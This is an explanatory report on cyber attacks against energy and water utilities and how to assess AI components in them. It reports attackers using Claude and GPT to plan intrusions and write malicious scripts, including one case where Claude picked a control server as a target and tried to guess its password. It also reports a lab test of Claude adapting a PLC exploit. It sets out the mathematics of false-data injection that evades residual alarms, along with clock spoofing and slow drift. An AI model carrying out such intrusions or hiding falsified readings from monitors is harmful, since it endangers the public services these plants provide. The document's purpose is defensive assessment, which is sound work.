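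The grid companies lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating because turbines can run without the remote terminal units that carry information and commands. CERT Polska warns that the attackers had enough access to put generation at risk too. But losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid that day. Supply therefore continued partly because of what the attackers chose to damage and partly because the farms made up a small share of the system.

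At the large heat and power plant, investigators found signs of intrusion dating from March 2025, including password theft and a marked interest in the industrial control systems. On 29 December, the attackers launched a "wiper", a program that destroys files, across the plant's office network. Security software, which used decoy files that raise an alarm when altered, stopped the wiper after it had started on more than 100 machines. A second attempt the same day also failed, but the attackers overwrote parts of some server disks by another method.

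### The plant that blamed its contractor

Poland's prime minister said in January that attackers had hit two heat and power plants (The Hacker News, 2026), but details of the second emerged only on 8 August. This smaller plant heats the homes of about 50,000 people. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attackers stopped several PLCs and set passwords on them so staff could not restart them. This shut down a steam turbine and the system that treats water for the plant's own use.

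The intruders got in through a wind farm, where a router connected to a private cellular network that the local grid company used to communicate with remote equipment. Any device on the network could connect to any other, including a controller at the heat plant with a factory-set password. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that used this route, but it found that the same network setting is common in Poland and believes it is widespread abroad.

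Staff began repairs at about 7:30 a.m., roughly half an hour after the attack on the controllers. They reset the PLCs and reloaded the control programs from backups, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. But the intruders stayed in the network until about 10:10, so for more than two and a half hours they could have attacked the plant again while staff were repairing it. The resets also erased the controllers' logs.

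The plant's staff did not know they were under attack. Maintenance was under way, and they assumed a contractor had made a mistake. The plant reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that day, and it needed more than three months to work out what had happened. An assessor should expect similar confusion when a learned model gives bad advice.

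### Who did it, and whether the weather mattered

Researchers disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska found that the attackers' servers and routers overlapped with those of a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. *Poland traces December cyberattacks on 30 energy sites to Russian spy agency* (Euromaidan Press) links that group to Russia's FSB. *Russia-linked Sandworm APT implicated in major cyber attack on Poland’s power grid* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the security company ESET instead attributed the attack with "medium confidence" to Sandworm, another Russia-aligned group. ESET relied on similarities between the wiper and Sandworm's earlier ones. CERT Polska considers those similarities too general to settle the matter but does not rule out that Sandworm took part.

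A utility doesn't need to settle which candidate was responsible. Both are experienced and patient, and an assessor can plan for either by assuming the attacker has had months of access before the attack. It is more useful to know that such a capable group got so far with factory-set passwords. An assessor who plans for a highly skilled attacker, the top level in IEC 62443, still has to check for weaknesses that a beginner could use.

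CERT Polska notes that the attacks coincided with snow and low temperatures, but it doesn't claim that the attackers chose the date for that reason. The holiday period may have mattered more, or neither may have mattered. The motive makes little difference for planning. Whatever it was, crews had to travel on winter roads to reach damaged equipment at some 30 scattered substations, and a longer stoppage at either heat plant would have been far more serious than in June.

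### What attackers have done with AI

Neither Polish report lists an AI component among the equipment the attackers damaged. AI appears only on the attackers' side, and in a small role. A language model probably wrote part of the wiper used against the manufacturing company, judging by the code's odd style and nonsensical comments. The wiper's method was apparently meant to be faster than overwriting whole files, but it was slower. The generated code helped the attackers in one way, because it contained nothing distinctive enough to help CERT Polska identify them.

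Dragos' *AI in the Breach* (May 2026) describes an intrusion in Mexico in which the attacker relied much more on language models. Dragos, an industrial security company, helped to investigate the attack on a water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area, one of several public bodies that the unknown attacker had breached. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and write the tools for it, and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the stolen data. Dragos examined more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts that the models had generated.

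The attacker had shown no prior interest in industrial equipment. While surveying the office network, Claude found a server that linked it to the control systems, classed it as important and recommended it as a target. Claude's automated attempt to guess the server's password failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the utility's OT. The techniques were already public, but work that would normally take days or weeks took hours. Defenders therefore have less time between a breach of the office network and an attempted attack on the plant.

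Three months later, the US government reported similar methods aimed directly at controllers. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026), published on 19 August, warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against a widely used family of PLCs. The main targets included energy, water, chemical and food companies. The agencies judged that the attackers were probably exploring the controllers and preparing for later disruption, but did not attribute any particular outage to the scripts. The attackers again got in by a familiar route, through controllers that owners had left reachable from the internet with old software or weak passwords.

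News coverage has linked this activity to more damaging attacks, but on weaker evidence. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) cites an official warning that attackers were using an AI-generated script against a type of device that played a key part in the summer's attacks on US water systems. The warning doesn't establish that AI helped cause those disruptions. The article also relays a report in *The Telegraph* that Iran-backed hackers forced a British power plant to shut down for four days, without affecting the country's wider supply. The type of plant and the equipment involved are not publicly known.

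### What models managed in tests

In September 2026, the security company Forescout published a controlled test of how well AI models could attack an industrial controller. Its researchers already had a working attack on one type of programmable logic controller (PLC) and asked Claude to adapt it to a similar one, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They first tried Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could crash the device but not take control of it. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded after the researchers steered it away from several dead ends. It later ruined the controller while trying to improve the attack.

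Getting the attack to work took only eight hours in total, but that speed depended on the expertise of the people in the room and the earlier attack they supplied. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* explains that Claude worked in interactive sessions with a researcher, whom it could ask for help. The test measured how well a model could adapt known work with the device on the bench, rather than whether it could find a new weakness in a running plant. It would still be unwise to assume that attackers' models will need human help, because both models tested are older than the strongest ones now available, and an assessment may have to hold for several years.

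Defenders can use the same abilities. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how researchers at a US national laboratory used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, much faster than they otherwise could have. A small utility could not afford a team of specialists to do this by hand, so cheaper simulated attacks may help it more than they help a large one.

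### Attacks with AI and attacks on AI

In discussions of AI and infrastructure, people often merge the claim that AI helps attackers with the claim that attackers target the AI components inside a utility, for example by evasion or data poisoning. The field evidence for the two claims is very different.

| Case | Attackers' use of AI | Reported attack on an AI component | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
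| Polish wind and solar farms | None reported | None | Grid companies lost contact; generation continued |
| Polish manufacturing company | A language model probably wrote part of the wiper | None | Attempted disruption |
| Smaller Polish heat plant | None reported | None | Short stoppage; customers kept heat and power |
| Mexican water utility | Models planned much of the intrusion and wrote its tools | None | Data theft; attempt to reach OT failed |
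| US controllers, August 2026 | AI-generated scripts | None | Exploration and preparation |

The first claim has good support, at least in its modest form, which is that AI saves attackers time and reduces the expertise they need. The evidence that AI has made an industrial attack more destructive is much weaker, since the most serious stoppage in the table involved no reported AI.

These cases include no example of the second claim. The evidence for it comes from laboratories, where researchers have repeatedly fooled learned detectors. Attackers may have tried this in a working plant without being noticed, since an attack through false data would leave the software intact and give investigators little reason to suspect it. They have also had few such targets, because few utilities have given a learned model direct control of anything important.

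The lack of recognised attacks on models is weak evidence that none have happened. If investigators recognised only one such attack in ten, the chance that they would miss all of ten attacks would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but the Polish heat plant suggests that low recognition is plausible, because staff there blamed a contractor even though the controllers had stopped completely.

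### Passwords before models?

Many practitioners think that utilities should worry about exposed devices and weak passwords long before they worry about attacks on models. Benny Czarny, who runs the security company OPSWAT, commented on the August advisory in Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026). He accepted that AI makes the problem more urgent but argued that the answer is still to close off the attackers' path to critical systems. The agencies likewise tell operators to list their controllers, update them, take them off the internet and tighten access, which would all be sensible even without AI.

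Attackers have little reason to study a utility's forecasting model if they can stop its pumps with a factory-set password. In Poland, operator computers with a different administrator password survived because the attackers failed to guess it. In Mexico, the password on one server seems to have kept the intruder out of the control systems.

Dragos agrees that the basics come first but argues that prevention alone will become less effective as models improve, so operators also need to monitor their industrial networks and respond to what they find. Dragos sells products for this, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the attack on the smaller Polish plant supports it. The attackers came in through a network that the plant did not run and reached its controllers without gaining access to its firewall.

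A weak password may also give an intruder access to a model's data, so weak passwords and attacks on models are not really competing explanations. An intruder who reaches the historian at the waterworks could delete it, which staff would notice within minutes, or poison the forecaster's training data, which staff might not notice for months. So far, attackers seem to have preferred attacks that are noticed quickly, perhaps because they are easier and have worked.

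A utility with a small budget should probably fix exposed controllers and factory-set passwords first, since the fixes are cheap and attackers are using these weaknesses now. Its assessment should still include attacks on models wherever a model acts on equipment or staff depend on it, because better passwords will not stop false data that come from a trusted supplier.

### Why combined events break the usual arithmetic

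Risk assessors commonly rank events by probability and leave out the rarest. To estimate the chance of two events happening at once, they usually take the shortcut of multiplying the two probabilities. This is correct only if the events are independent, and an attacker can deliberately make them dependent.

Suppose that a power line serving the waterworks fails on one day in a hundred, so *o* = 0.01, and that its demand model makes a serious error on one day in fifty, so *m* = 0.02. If the two are independent, they coincide with probability

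*om* = 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002,

or once every 5,000 days. That is almost 14 years. A utility that plans only for events expected at least once a decade would drop this one from its list.

Now suppose that one line outage in ten is sabotage, by someone who waits for a serious model error or causes one. Let *a* be that share, here 0.1. Deliberate outages always coincide with an error, while the rest coincide only by chance, so the joint probability is

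*o*[*a* + (1 − *a*)*m*] = 0.01 × [0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02] = 0.00118.

The two events now coincide about once in 850 days, nearly six times as often, although neither has become more common. A utility with accurate records of its line outages and model errors could still miss the change, because only the timing is different.

The table varies the assumptions. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Assumption | Joint probability per day | About once in |
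|---|---|---|
| Outages and errors are independent | 0.0002 | 5,000 days |
| One outage in ten is deliberate and always timed to an error | 0.00118 | 850 days |
| The same, but the timing works only half the time | 0.00069 | 1,450 days |
| Timing always works, but model errors are ten times rarer | 0.00102 | 980 days |
| No attacker, but storms cause both | 0.00245 | 410 days |

The fourth row is most relevant to anyone buying a better model. If the events were independent, cutting errors from one day in fifty to one in five hundred would make the joint event ten times rarer. But if an attacker can still find or create an error when needed, the interval between joint events grows only from about 850 to 980 days. Against such an attacker, making sure the pumps can run safely during an error would help more than improving the model's average accuracy.

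The last row has no attacker and assumes a storm on one day in fifty, with a 30 per cent chance of a line outage and a 40 per cent chance of a serious model error on a storm day. The overall rates of outages and errors stay at 0.01 and 0.02, but most of the outages and many of the errors now fall on storm days. A forecasting model may well be least accurate in storms because its training data contain so few of them. An attacker who waits for bad weather gets much of this effect without extra effort.

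The calculation is useful for testing how much a conclusion depends on assuming that events are independent. If a modest value of *a* moves an event across the planning threshold, the assessor should keep the event and assess what the utility would lose if it happened. These figures don't predict how often attacks will happen, because the share of deliberate outages could be zero for ten years and then jump in a week, and it can change in response to what the defenders do.

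This problem also arises outside cyber attacks. *Definitions and taxonomy for High Impact Low Probability (HILP) and outlier events* proposes a classification for rare disasters partly because events with simultaneous or cascading failures often fall below the usual risk thresholds.

### Naming the threat or ignoring the cause

A scenario-based assessment specifies a threat, such as an intruder falsifying a tank-level reading during an ice storm, and follows its effects. A threat-agnostic assessment examines how the service would cope if the reading were unavailable or wrong, without specifying the cause, which could be an intruder, a lightning strike or a mouse damaging a cable.

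Because scenarios are specific, an assessor can test one, time the response and trace a failure to a particular password or road. Cyber resilience methods in particular tend to need scenarios. *A Multidimensional Cyber Threat Scenario Enumeration Model for Resilience Engineering* starts from the point that nobody can apply such a method without knowing which threats to apply it to. It also finds that lists of threats based on past attacks are incomplete, while lists that combine every possible step of an attack become too long to manage.

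Trump, Mitoulis and colleagues, in *Threat-agnostic resilience* (2025), make the case for leaving the cause open. They argue that predefined scenarios miss new combinations of threats and the way failures spread, so a system designed around them may cope badly with anything else. They recommend strengthening five general properties instead:

- *Modularity* means that staff can separate, repair or replace one part without stopping the rest.
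- *Distributedness* means that the service doesn't depend on one central site or controller.
- *Redundancy* means having spare components or routes.
- *Diversity* means that the components differ, so that one weakness does not affect them all.
- *Plasticity* is the ability to change how the system works when conditions change.

The smaller Polish heat plant is strong evidence for this approach. CERT Polska had never seen an attack come through a private cellular network, so a list drawn from past incidents would have left it out. The plant recovered anyway because it had backups of its control programs and its staff acted quickly, starting the repair while they still had the wrong explanation for the stoppage.

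But the same morning shows why the cause matters. Resetting the controllers is a reasonable response to a contractor's mistake. Here an intruder was still in the network, so the staff risked losing the plant again, and the reset destroyed evidence that could have helped show how the intruder got in. In a purely threat-agnostic exercise, assessors might record a quick recovery and miss both problems.

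The wind and solar farms had a different weakness, which was that they used similar equipment with the same careless password habits. This let attackers hit at least 30 sites in a day, even though the sites were about as distributed as a power supply can be. Trump and colleagues do not treat any one property as sufficient, and they warn that simple duplication may not help against failures with a common cause. This warning matters more for attacks than for storms, because an intelligent attacker can look for a setting that every site shares.

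Measurement is also difficult. Trump and colleagues suggest, for example, a redundancy ratio, which is the number of redundant components divided by the total. If the waterworks had two level sensors and needed only one, the ratio would be 0.5. It would still be 0.5 if both sensors sent their readings through the same historian, where one intruder could alter both. Trump and colleagues acknowledge that the data for such measures are often unavailable and that the effect of any one property is hard to isolate.

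The two camps overlap in practice. Trump and colleagues propose a framework with a stress-testing step that can use predefined threat scenarios. Linkov and Trump favour resilience over traditional risk management, but accept that the traditional approach helps against well-studied threats. *Resilience stress testing for critical infrastructure* (2022) recommends a tiered approach that combines the two approaches, and *Stress-testing the resilience of critical infrastructures exposed to polycrises* uses indicators for both the threat and the threatened assets.

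It makes sense for a utility with AI components to start with possible failures, without specifying their cause. There is no good record of attacks on learned models to draw scenarios from, but the utility can still consider what would happen if a model were wrong for a day. It can then consider specific attackers to work out which failures one attacker could cause together and whether that attacker would interfere with the repairs.

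### A short list for the waterworks

Even a small system has too many combinations of failures to test. If eight things can fail at the waterworks, there are 28 possible pairs and 56 groups of three. The minimal cut sets from the dependency graph narrow the list. The assessor can then ask which of them an attacker could cause from one place, and which of them bad weather would make more likely or harder to repair.

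For the waterworks, the result might look like this.

| Event to plan for | What fails together | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder locks the PLC on a mild day | Automatic pumping and remote control | It resembles the 2026 attacks on US water utilities |
| Someone falsifies the tank level during an ice storm | The level reading and the road to the tank | It is a minimal cut set |
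| The supplier sends a faulty or malicious model update in the hottest week | The demand forecast and the spare water in the tank | The update needs no break-in at the plant |
| An intruder stops the PLC and stays in the network during repairs | Automatic pumping and confidence in each repair | It resembles the attack on the smaller Polish heat plant |
| The level reading, forecast and remote link are all lost for 24 hours | Everything except a person at the tank | No cause is given, so staff cannot rehearse a single answer |

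Each event needs enough detail for two assessors to run it the same way, including the starting water level, the weather, what the intruder can reach and how long the intruder stays. These details can decide the result. If the level is 3 metres when the pump stops, the town has two and a half hours of water at its average use. The intruders at the Polish plant stayed slightly longer than that after the repairs began.

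The list should also change over time. A new attack elsewhere or a change in a model's authority is a reason to add an event. If the waterworks later lets its forecaster switch the pump directly, the third event becomes much more serious, even if no attacker has learned anything new.

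## Testing whether false sensor readings can pass unnoticed

The ice-storm event on the waterworks' list depends on someone being able to falsify a reading without staff noticing. An assessor can test whether this is possible, because most networks have more meters than they need and a false reading tends to contradict the true ones. The mathematics is best developed for power grids, where control centres routinely check their readings against each other.

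The basic method uses no AI, but it belongs in the assessment because learned models may take its results as input and some researchers now propose replacing it with a neural network.

### How a control centre checks its readings

State estimation means computing the most likely condition of a whole network from redundant, noisy measurements. In the simplest version for a power grid, the unknowns are phase angles. The grid's voltage rises and falls 50 or 60 times a second, and the phase angle at each location is how far the voltage cycle there runs ahead of or behind the cycle at a reference point. Power flows along a line roughly in proportion to the difference between the angles at its two ends, so an operator can use the angles to work out how heavily each line is loaded.

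If *x* is the list of *n* unknown angles and *z* the list of *m* readings, then

*z* = *Hx* + *e*.

*H* is a table of numbers with one row for each reading. It depends on which lines are connected and on their electrical properties. The last term, *e*, is meter error. With more readings than unknowns, usually no set of angles fits them all exactly, so the control centre chooses the estimate with the smallest weighted sum of squared mismatches:

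*x̂* = (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*Wz*.

*W* holds the weights, which are larger for more accurate meters. The residual, *r* = *z* − *Hx̂*, is the difference between the actual meter readings and those expected if the estimate is right. An alarm sounds when the residual's norm, or overall size, exceeds a threshold *τ*. Engineers choose *τ* so that ordinary meter error causes a false alarm in only a small share of checks, such as 5 per cent.

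Suppose a grid has two unknown angles and three equally accurate readings: angle 1, angle 2 and the difference between them. The rows of *H* are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). Without meter error, the true readings in radians are (0.10, 0.04, 0.06). The third equals the first minus the second, so the residual is zero.

Now suppose someone raises only the third reading, to 0.09. No pair of angles fits all three readings any more. The least-squares estimate is 0.11 for angle 1 and 0.03 for angle 2, a difference of 0.08. Each reading differs from its estimated value by 0.01, so the norm of the residual is √(3 × 0.01²), or about 0.017. If the meters have a typical error of 0.005, an alarm set for a 5 per cent false alarm rate would sound when the norm exceeds about 0.0098, so this change would trigger it.

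### Why a coordinated change leaves no trace

The attacker can avoid the alarm by raising the first reading too, which gives (0.13, 0.04, 0.09). Because 0.13 − 0.04 = 0.09, the residual is zero again. The control centre now estimates the difference as 0.09, which is 50 per cent too high, and all its meter readings are consistent with that estimate.

This is a false data injection, which means altering measurements so that the system computes a wrong picture of the process. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that the same trick works on a network of any size. Let *a* be the list of changes to the readings, and suppose that *a* = *Hc* for some list of numbers *c*. The new estimate is

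*x̂*ₐ = (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*W*(*z* + *Hc*) = *x̂* + *c*,

because the terms in front of *c* cancel out. The new residual is

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*,

which is the old residual. If the true readings passed the check, the false ones will pass too. In the example, *c* is (0.03, 0) and *Hc* is (0.03, 0, 0.03).

Lowering the alarm threshold does not help, because the false readings leave the residual unchanged regardless of the size of *c*. The alarm tests only whether the readings are consistent with one another, and these are consistent because they describe a condition that the grid could be in.

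### What the attacker needs

Such an attack is hard. The attacker has to know *H*, which changes whenever the operator takes a line out for maintenance or loses one in a fault. Normally only the control centre has the current version. The attacker must also alter the right readings together, either at the meters or between the meters and the estimator.

In the three-reading example, a perfectly hidden change requires altering at least two readings, and any two are enough. More generally, Liu, Ning and Reiter proved that someone who controls more than *m* − *n* meters can always construct a hidden change, whichever meters they are. A carefully chosen set of meters can be much smaller. In simulations of a standard test network with 300 buses (points where lines and equipment connect) and 1,122 meters, 10 meters were enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one chosen angle.

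An attacker without this knowledge can still exploit the error that the alarm tolerates. In the example, raising the third reading by 0.01 produces a residual of about 0.006, which is below the alarm level, but increases the estimated difference by 11 per cent.

Liu, Ning and Reiter point out that experienced operators might spot an attack that the alarm misses. This is plausible when an operator has other information, such as a phone call from a substation. Operators' experience offers less protection where a learned controller uses the estimate automatically. A wrong estimate of the grid's state can lead a person or a program to overload a line.

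### Securing enough of the readings

Suppose the utility secures the first two readings so that nobody can alter them. The first two entries of *a*, which are *c*₁ and *c*₂, must then be zero. The third entry, *c*₁ − *c*₂, is therefore also zero, so no hidden change is possible. If the utility secured only the first reading, an attacker could still report (0.10, 0.01, 0.09), which has zero residual.

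In a larger network, the secured readings must determine every unknown on their own. Engineers call a smallest set that can do this a basic measurement set. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that protecting such a set is both necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid* (2016) gives the intuition: operators can use the estimate from the trusted readings to check the estimate from all the readings.

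A basic set contains as many readings as there are unknowns, so it can be expensive to secure. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) uses a 118-bus model with 591 readings and 235 unknowns, so securing a basic set would mean protecting 40 per cent of the readings. The work could take years, and *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis* warns that securing meters in a random order may leave much of the grid exposed in the meantime. It proposes starting with a smaller group of meters that fully protects the most important unknowns.

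The calculation also depends on correct network data. *Protection Placement for State Estimation Measurement Data Integrity* (2018) notes that the usual numerical test is sensitive to the recorded electrical properties of the lines, so it instead uses a test based on how the network is connected.

### Alternating current and imperfect knowledge

Engineers use the equation *z* = *Hx* + *e*, known as the direct-current (DC) model, to approximate alternating-current (AC) grids. A full AC model replaces *Hx* with a nonlinear function *h*(*x*), and the computer solves for *x* by repeated approximation. *H* then describes the grid accurately only near its present operating condition, so a change calculated from *H* no longer cancels out exactly.

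In *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010) tested coordinated changes to sensor readings on actual control-centre software with a nonlinear estimator, using an example network of 14 substations. Very large changes passed undetected in the cases they studied. However, a large change calculated for one operating condition may set off the alarm in another, and an attacker's simple model ignores limits that the real estimator enforces.

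Teixeira and colleagues also use a measure that suits an assessment, the smallest number of readings that an attacker would have to alter to hide a change in a given one. In the three-reading example, this number is two for every reading. In a real network, a low number shows where an extra or better-protected sensor would help most.

Keeping *H* secret helps, but an attacker may not need it. *Targeted False Data Injection Attacks Against AC State Estimation Without Network Parameters* (2021) describes an attack that uses synchronised grid measurements instead of the protected network data. An attacker can also estimate the structure of *H* from past readings. In *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) calculate that the part of the change that remains visible shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of past snapshots, so quadrupling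 the data halves the visible part. A utility therefore has reason to protect its historian, the database of past readings, even from an intruder who can only read it.

### False clocks and disturbed sensors

Some grid sensors, called phasor measurement units, record phase angles directly. To compare angles at two distant sites, their clocks must agree very closely. They usually take the time from satellite signals or over a network, and an attacker who interferes with either can shift the angle without touching the data. Delcourt and Le Boudec (2020), in *Security Measures for Grids against Rank-1 Undetectable Time-Synchronization Attacks*, give the shift as

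*α* = 2π*fd*,

where *f* is the grid frequency and *d* the clock error in seconds. At 50 hertz, an error of about 95 microseconds shifts an angle by 0.03 radians, the amount in the example.

Whether the residual alarm sounds depends on where the other readings come from. If a power meter that doesn't rely on the faulty clock supplies the third reading, the result is (0.13, 0.04, 0.06) and the alarm sounds. But if the system calculates the third reading by subtracting one clocked angle from the other, that reading is not an independent check, and the result is (0.13, 0.04, 0.09). This is the same hidden change as before, but here the attacker has interfered with only one clock.

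Encryption does not help, because the sensor itself produces the shifted angle. Delcourt and Le Boudec instead add measurement points until the network's layout no longer allows certain undetectable clock attacks. Other attacks remain possible at particular combinations of readings, which Delcourt and Le Boudec consider very unlikely, though they still recommend monitoring how close the grid comes to them. In their simulation of a 39-bus network with real load profiles, the readings stayed far from the vulnerable combinations.

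Slow changes are also hard to catch. *Undetectable GPS-Spoofing Attack on Time Series Phasor Measurement Unit Data* (2022) shows that a clock can drift far in steps so small that every snapshot passes the residual check.

The water tank has the same weakness. A simple program that compared changes in the tank's level with the flow in and out would detect a sudden drop of 1.5 metres in the level reading. But a reading that drifted down by 5 centimetres a day would be 1.5 metres too low after a month, enough to make the tank overflow. That drift corresponds to about 0.2 cubic metres an hour, less than 0.2 per cent of the town's average use. The flow meters are unlikely to be accurate enough to show it.

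The drift could come from a worn part, altered data or someone physically disturbing the sensor or its immediate surroundings. In the last case, the sensor may be correctly reporting a condition that exists only where it sits. The table shows what common checks would miss.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption and message authentication | Readings that someone alters in transit | Readings that are already wrong when the sensor sends them |
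| Limits on plausible values | A tank level of minus 40 metres | A plausible but wrong level |
| Residual alarm on single snapshots | Readings that clearly contradict one another | Coordinated changes and some slow clock drift |
| Comparing the tank's level with its flows | Sudden jumps in the level reading | Drift smaller than the flow meters' own error |
| A person reading a separate mechanical gauge | A wrong level reading, whatever the cause | Anything that happens between visits |

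### Generated readings that agree too well

Attackers who don't know *H* might train a neural network on past readings and use it to generate a complete set of false readings. Liu, Wu and Liu found that such sets can leave a statistical trace because the readings agree with one another too well.

Real readings combine the largely predictable state of the grid with random meter error. A neural network trained to minimise its average squared error tends to reproduce the grid state but smooth away the meter error. Its readings therefore leave an abnormally small residual, which does not trigger the usual alarm because that alarm responds only to large residuals.

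The test uses the number

*J* = Σ(*rᵢ*/*σᵢ*)²,

where *rᵢ* is the residual of one reading and *σᵢ* is that meter's typical error. In normal operation, *J* should be close to *m* − *n*, which is 356 in the 118-bus model. The simulated median was 355. For three kinds of generated attack, the medians were between 8 and 16.

The remedy is to raise an alarm when *J* is too high or too low. Liu, Wu and Liu simulated 8,000 normal snapshots for each of two AC networks, with 14 and 118 buses, and set both limits from normal data alone. This two-sided test detected 89 to 99 per cent of the generated attacks, while the usual alarm detected at most 5 per cent. Three standard outlier detectors, which raise an alarm when data lie far from the normal pattern, did no better than the usual alarm because the generated readings were too close to the average.

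The test needs little extra computation, since control centres already calculate *J*. Its false-alarm rate was about 4 per cent, which would mean about twelve false alarms a day if the estimator ran every five minutes. A utility would probably want to wait for several low values in a row before raising an alarm. The method also depends on knowing the meters' normal errors. In one set of trials, the detection rate fell from almost 100 per cent to 70 per cent when the errors of different meters were correlated.

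Liu, Wu and Liu did not test attackers who know about the two-sided alarm and might put realistic noise back into their data. The alarm also does not help detect an attack of exactly *a* = *Hc* added to real readings, because the readings keep their real meter error and *J* does not change.

### Learning which readings belong together

Null-space detection looks for readings that break the physical relationships between sensors. In the three-reading example, angle 1 minus angle 2 minus the measured difference must equal zero, apart from meter error. If each set of readings is a point in space, the valid points lie on a plane, and the detector measures how far a new point is from the plane.

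Li and colleagues learn this plane from past readings, so the detector doesn't need *H*. Their main contribution is to prepare the data by rescaling each snapshot as a whole and then subtracting the average snapshot. Programmers often rescale each sensor's readings separately so that all sensors have a similar spread, but this tilts the plane so that it no longer matches the physics.

The tests covered four networks of 14 to 118 buses and used small changes chosen to have a large effect on the estimate. In one demonstration, the estimated state moved by more than 5 per cent while the ordinary residual stayed very low. The new detector identified the attack period in all four networks, while the learned detectors used for comparison were inconsistent.

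The detector worked up to a meter error of about 0.01 on the normalised scale that grid engineers use, which is roughly the level they consider typical for these sensors. At errors above about 0.08, an attacker could shift the state by 5 per cent unnoticed. The detector also tolerated missing data better on the larger network. Its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, fell by less than 0.2 with up to 134 meters missing from the 118-bus network, or up to five from the 14-bus network. Under the AC model, the valid points lie on a curved surface, and the results were noisier.

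An attack that satisfies *a* = *Hc* exactly moves the readings along the plane, so a detector would miss it even if it had learned the plane perfectly. Li and colleagues argue that defenders still have an advantage, because an attacker who has to estimate the plane needs a more precise estimate than the defenders do. That may be true of an outsider, but someone who has stolen the control centre's own network model would not need to estimate the plane.

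### An estimator that has learned the physics

Falas, Asprou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Without Adversarial Training*, try to make the estimate itself less sensitive to false readings. They use a physics-informed neural network, which training penalizes both for wrong answers and for answers that violate the power flow equations. Their version adjusts the balance between the two penalties as it learns.

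The model was trained on 14,822 normal snapshots of the 118-bus network and no attacks. It was then tested on false readings in three parts of the grid, all consistent with the AC equations and within set residual limits. Its average error was 55 per cent lower than that of a similar model with a fixed balance. The improvement ranged from 17 to 76 per cent, varying with the location and how closely the attack had to match the normal residuals.

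This is useful evidence about how to train such a network, but a utility deciding whether to replace its existing estimator would also want a comparison with least squares, which the study doesn't include. The network reduces the error in the estimate, but it doesn't alert anyone that the readings are false.

Another concern is that the network learned only from steady, normal conditions. If it resists false readings partly by favouring states like those in its training data, it might also underestimate a real emergency. An assessor should test it on data from real storms and outages as well as on attacks.

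In *Pseudo-Feature Padding*, Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2026) try to protect learned detectors, rather than the estimator, by adding random inputs that an attacker cannot predict. Their detector caught 92 to 96 per cent of specially crafted attacks on DC models, compared with 30 to 40 per cent for a plain network. But padding the input with zeros caught 93 to 95 per cent, so the randomness may add little. They assume the attacker does not know about the padding and leave adaptive attacks for later work.

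### The RESILAGENT benchmark

*RESILAGENT* (Kekatos, Koutidis and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a proposed design for grids facing cyber attack, sabotage and severe weather at the same time. Learned detectors and language-model agents would combine warnings from different sources, a digital twin would simulate possible responses, and a tamper-evident log would record what happened. The language model would not control the grid directly, and operators would have to approve any high-impact action.

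A small benchmark on the 14-bus network tests parts of the design. It reports AUC, which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attacked snapshot higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would have an AUC of 1.

| Detector | What it uses | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical classifier | Physical residuals | 0.82 |
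| Isolation forest, a standard outlier detector | No physics and no labelled attacks | 0.75 |
| Small neural network | Raw readings | 0.61 |

In a separate run, the score was 0.807 with the physical residuals alone and 0.838 with an added cyber signal, the rate at which commands were written to the control system.

The first result supports giving a detector physical information, at least when data are scarce. Kekatos and colleagues had only 800 snapshots, and they attribute the neural network's poor score partly to the small sample. The gain from the cyber signal is harder to interpret because the signal was synthetic. The researchers chose how much it would rise during an attack, and an intruder who sent commands at the normal rate would not cause that rise.

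The simulated attacks were also fairly easy to catch. Each one added random offsets to the voltage readings at two randomly chosen buses without trying to make the false readings consistent with the rest, much like raising only the third reading in the example. A coordinated attack, *a* = *Hc*, would leave an ordinary least-squares residual unchanged, so any detector that relied on that residual would do no better than guessing.

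The benchmark calculates its residuals with a digital twin, which could help detect false readings if the twin has a trustworthy source of information. But a real twin has to be updated to match the grid. If it is updated with the same falsified readings, it will drift towards the attacker's false values. Kekatos and colleagues call the benchmark a "proxy evaluation" and do not claim that it validates the system for a real grid operator.

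Speed is less of a problem. The twin checked the loss of each of 15 network elements in about a quarter of a second, and the estimated total time for the simulation and the language model's advice was about 17 seconds. Seventeen seconds is far too slow for the relays that isolate electrical faults, but reasonable for advice to a person.

### Running the test on a real network

An assessor can look for hidden changes without attacking anything, using only recorded readings, the current *H* and an offline copy of the estimator.

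The dependency graph shows which readings share a gateway, historian, clock or supplier. For each shared point, the assessor removes the affected readings from *H* and checks whether the rest can still determine every unknown. If they cannot, someone who controlled that point could make a hidden change. In the three-reading example, a gateway that carries only reading 2 passes this test, but one that carries readings 1 and 3 fails because reading 2 alone cannot determine both angles.

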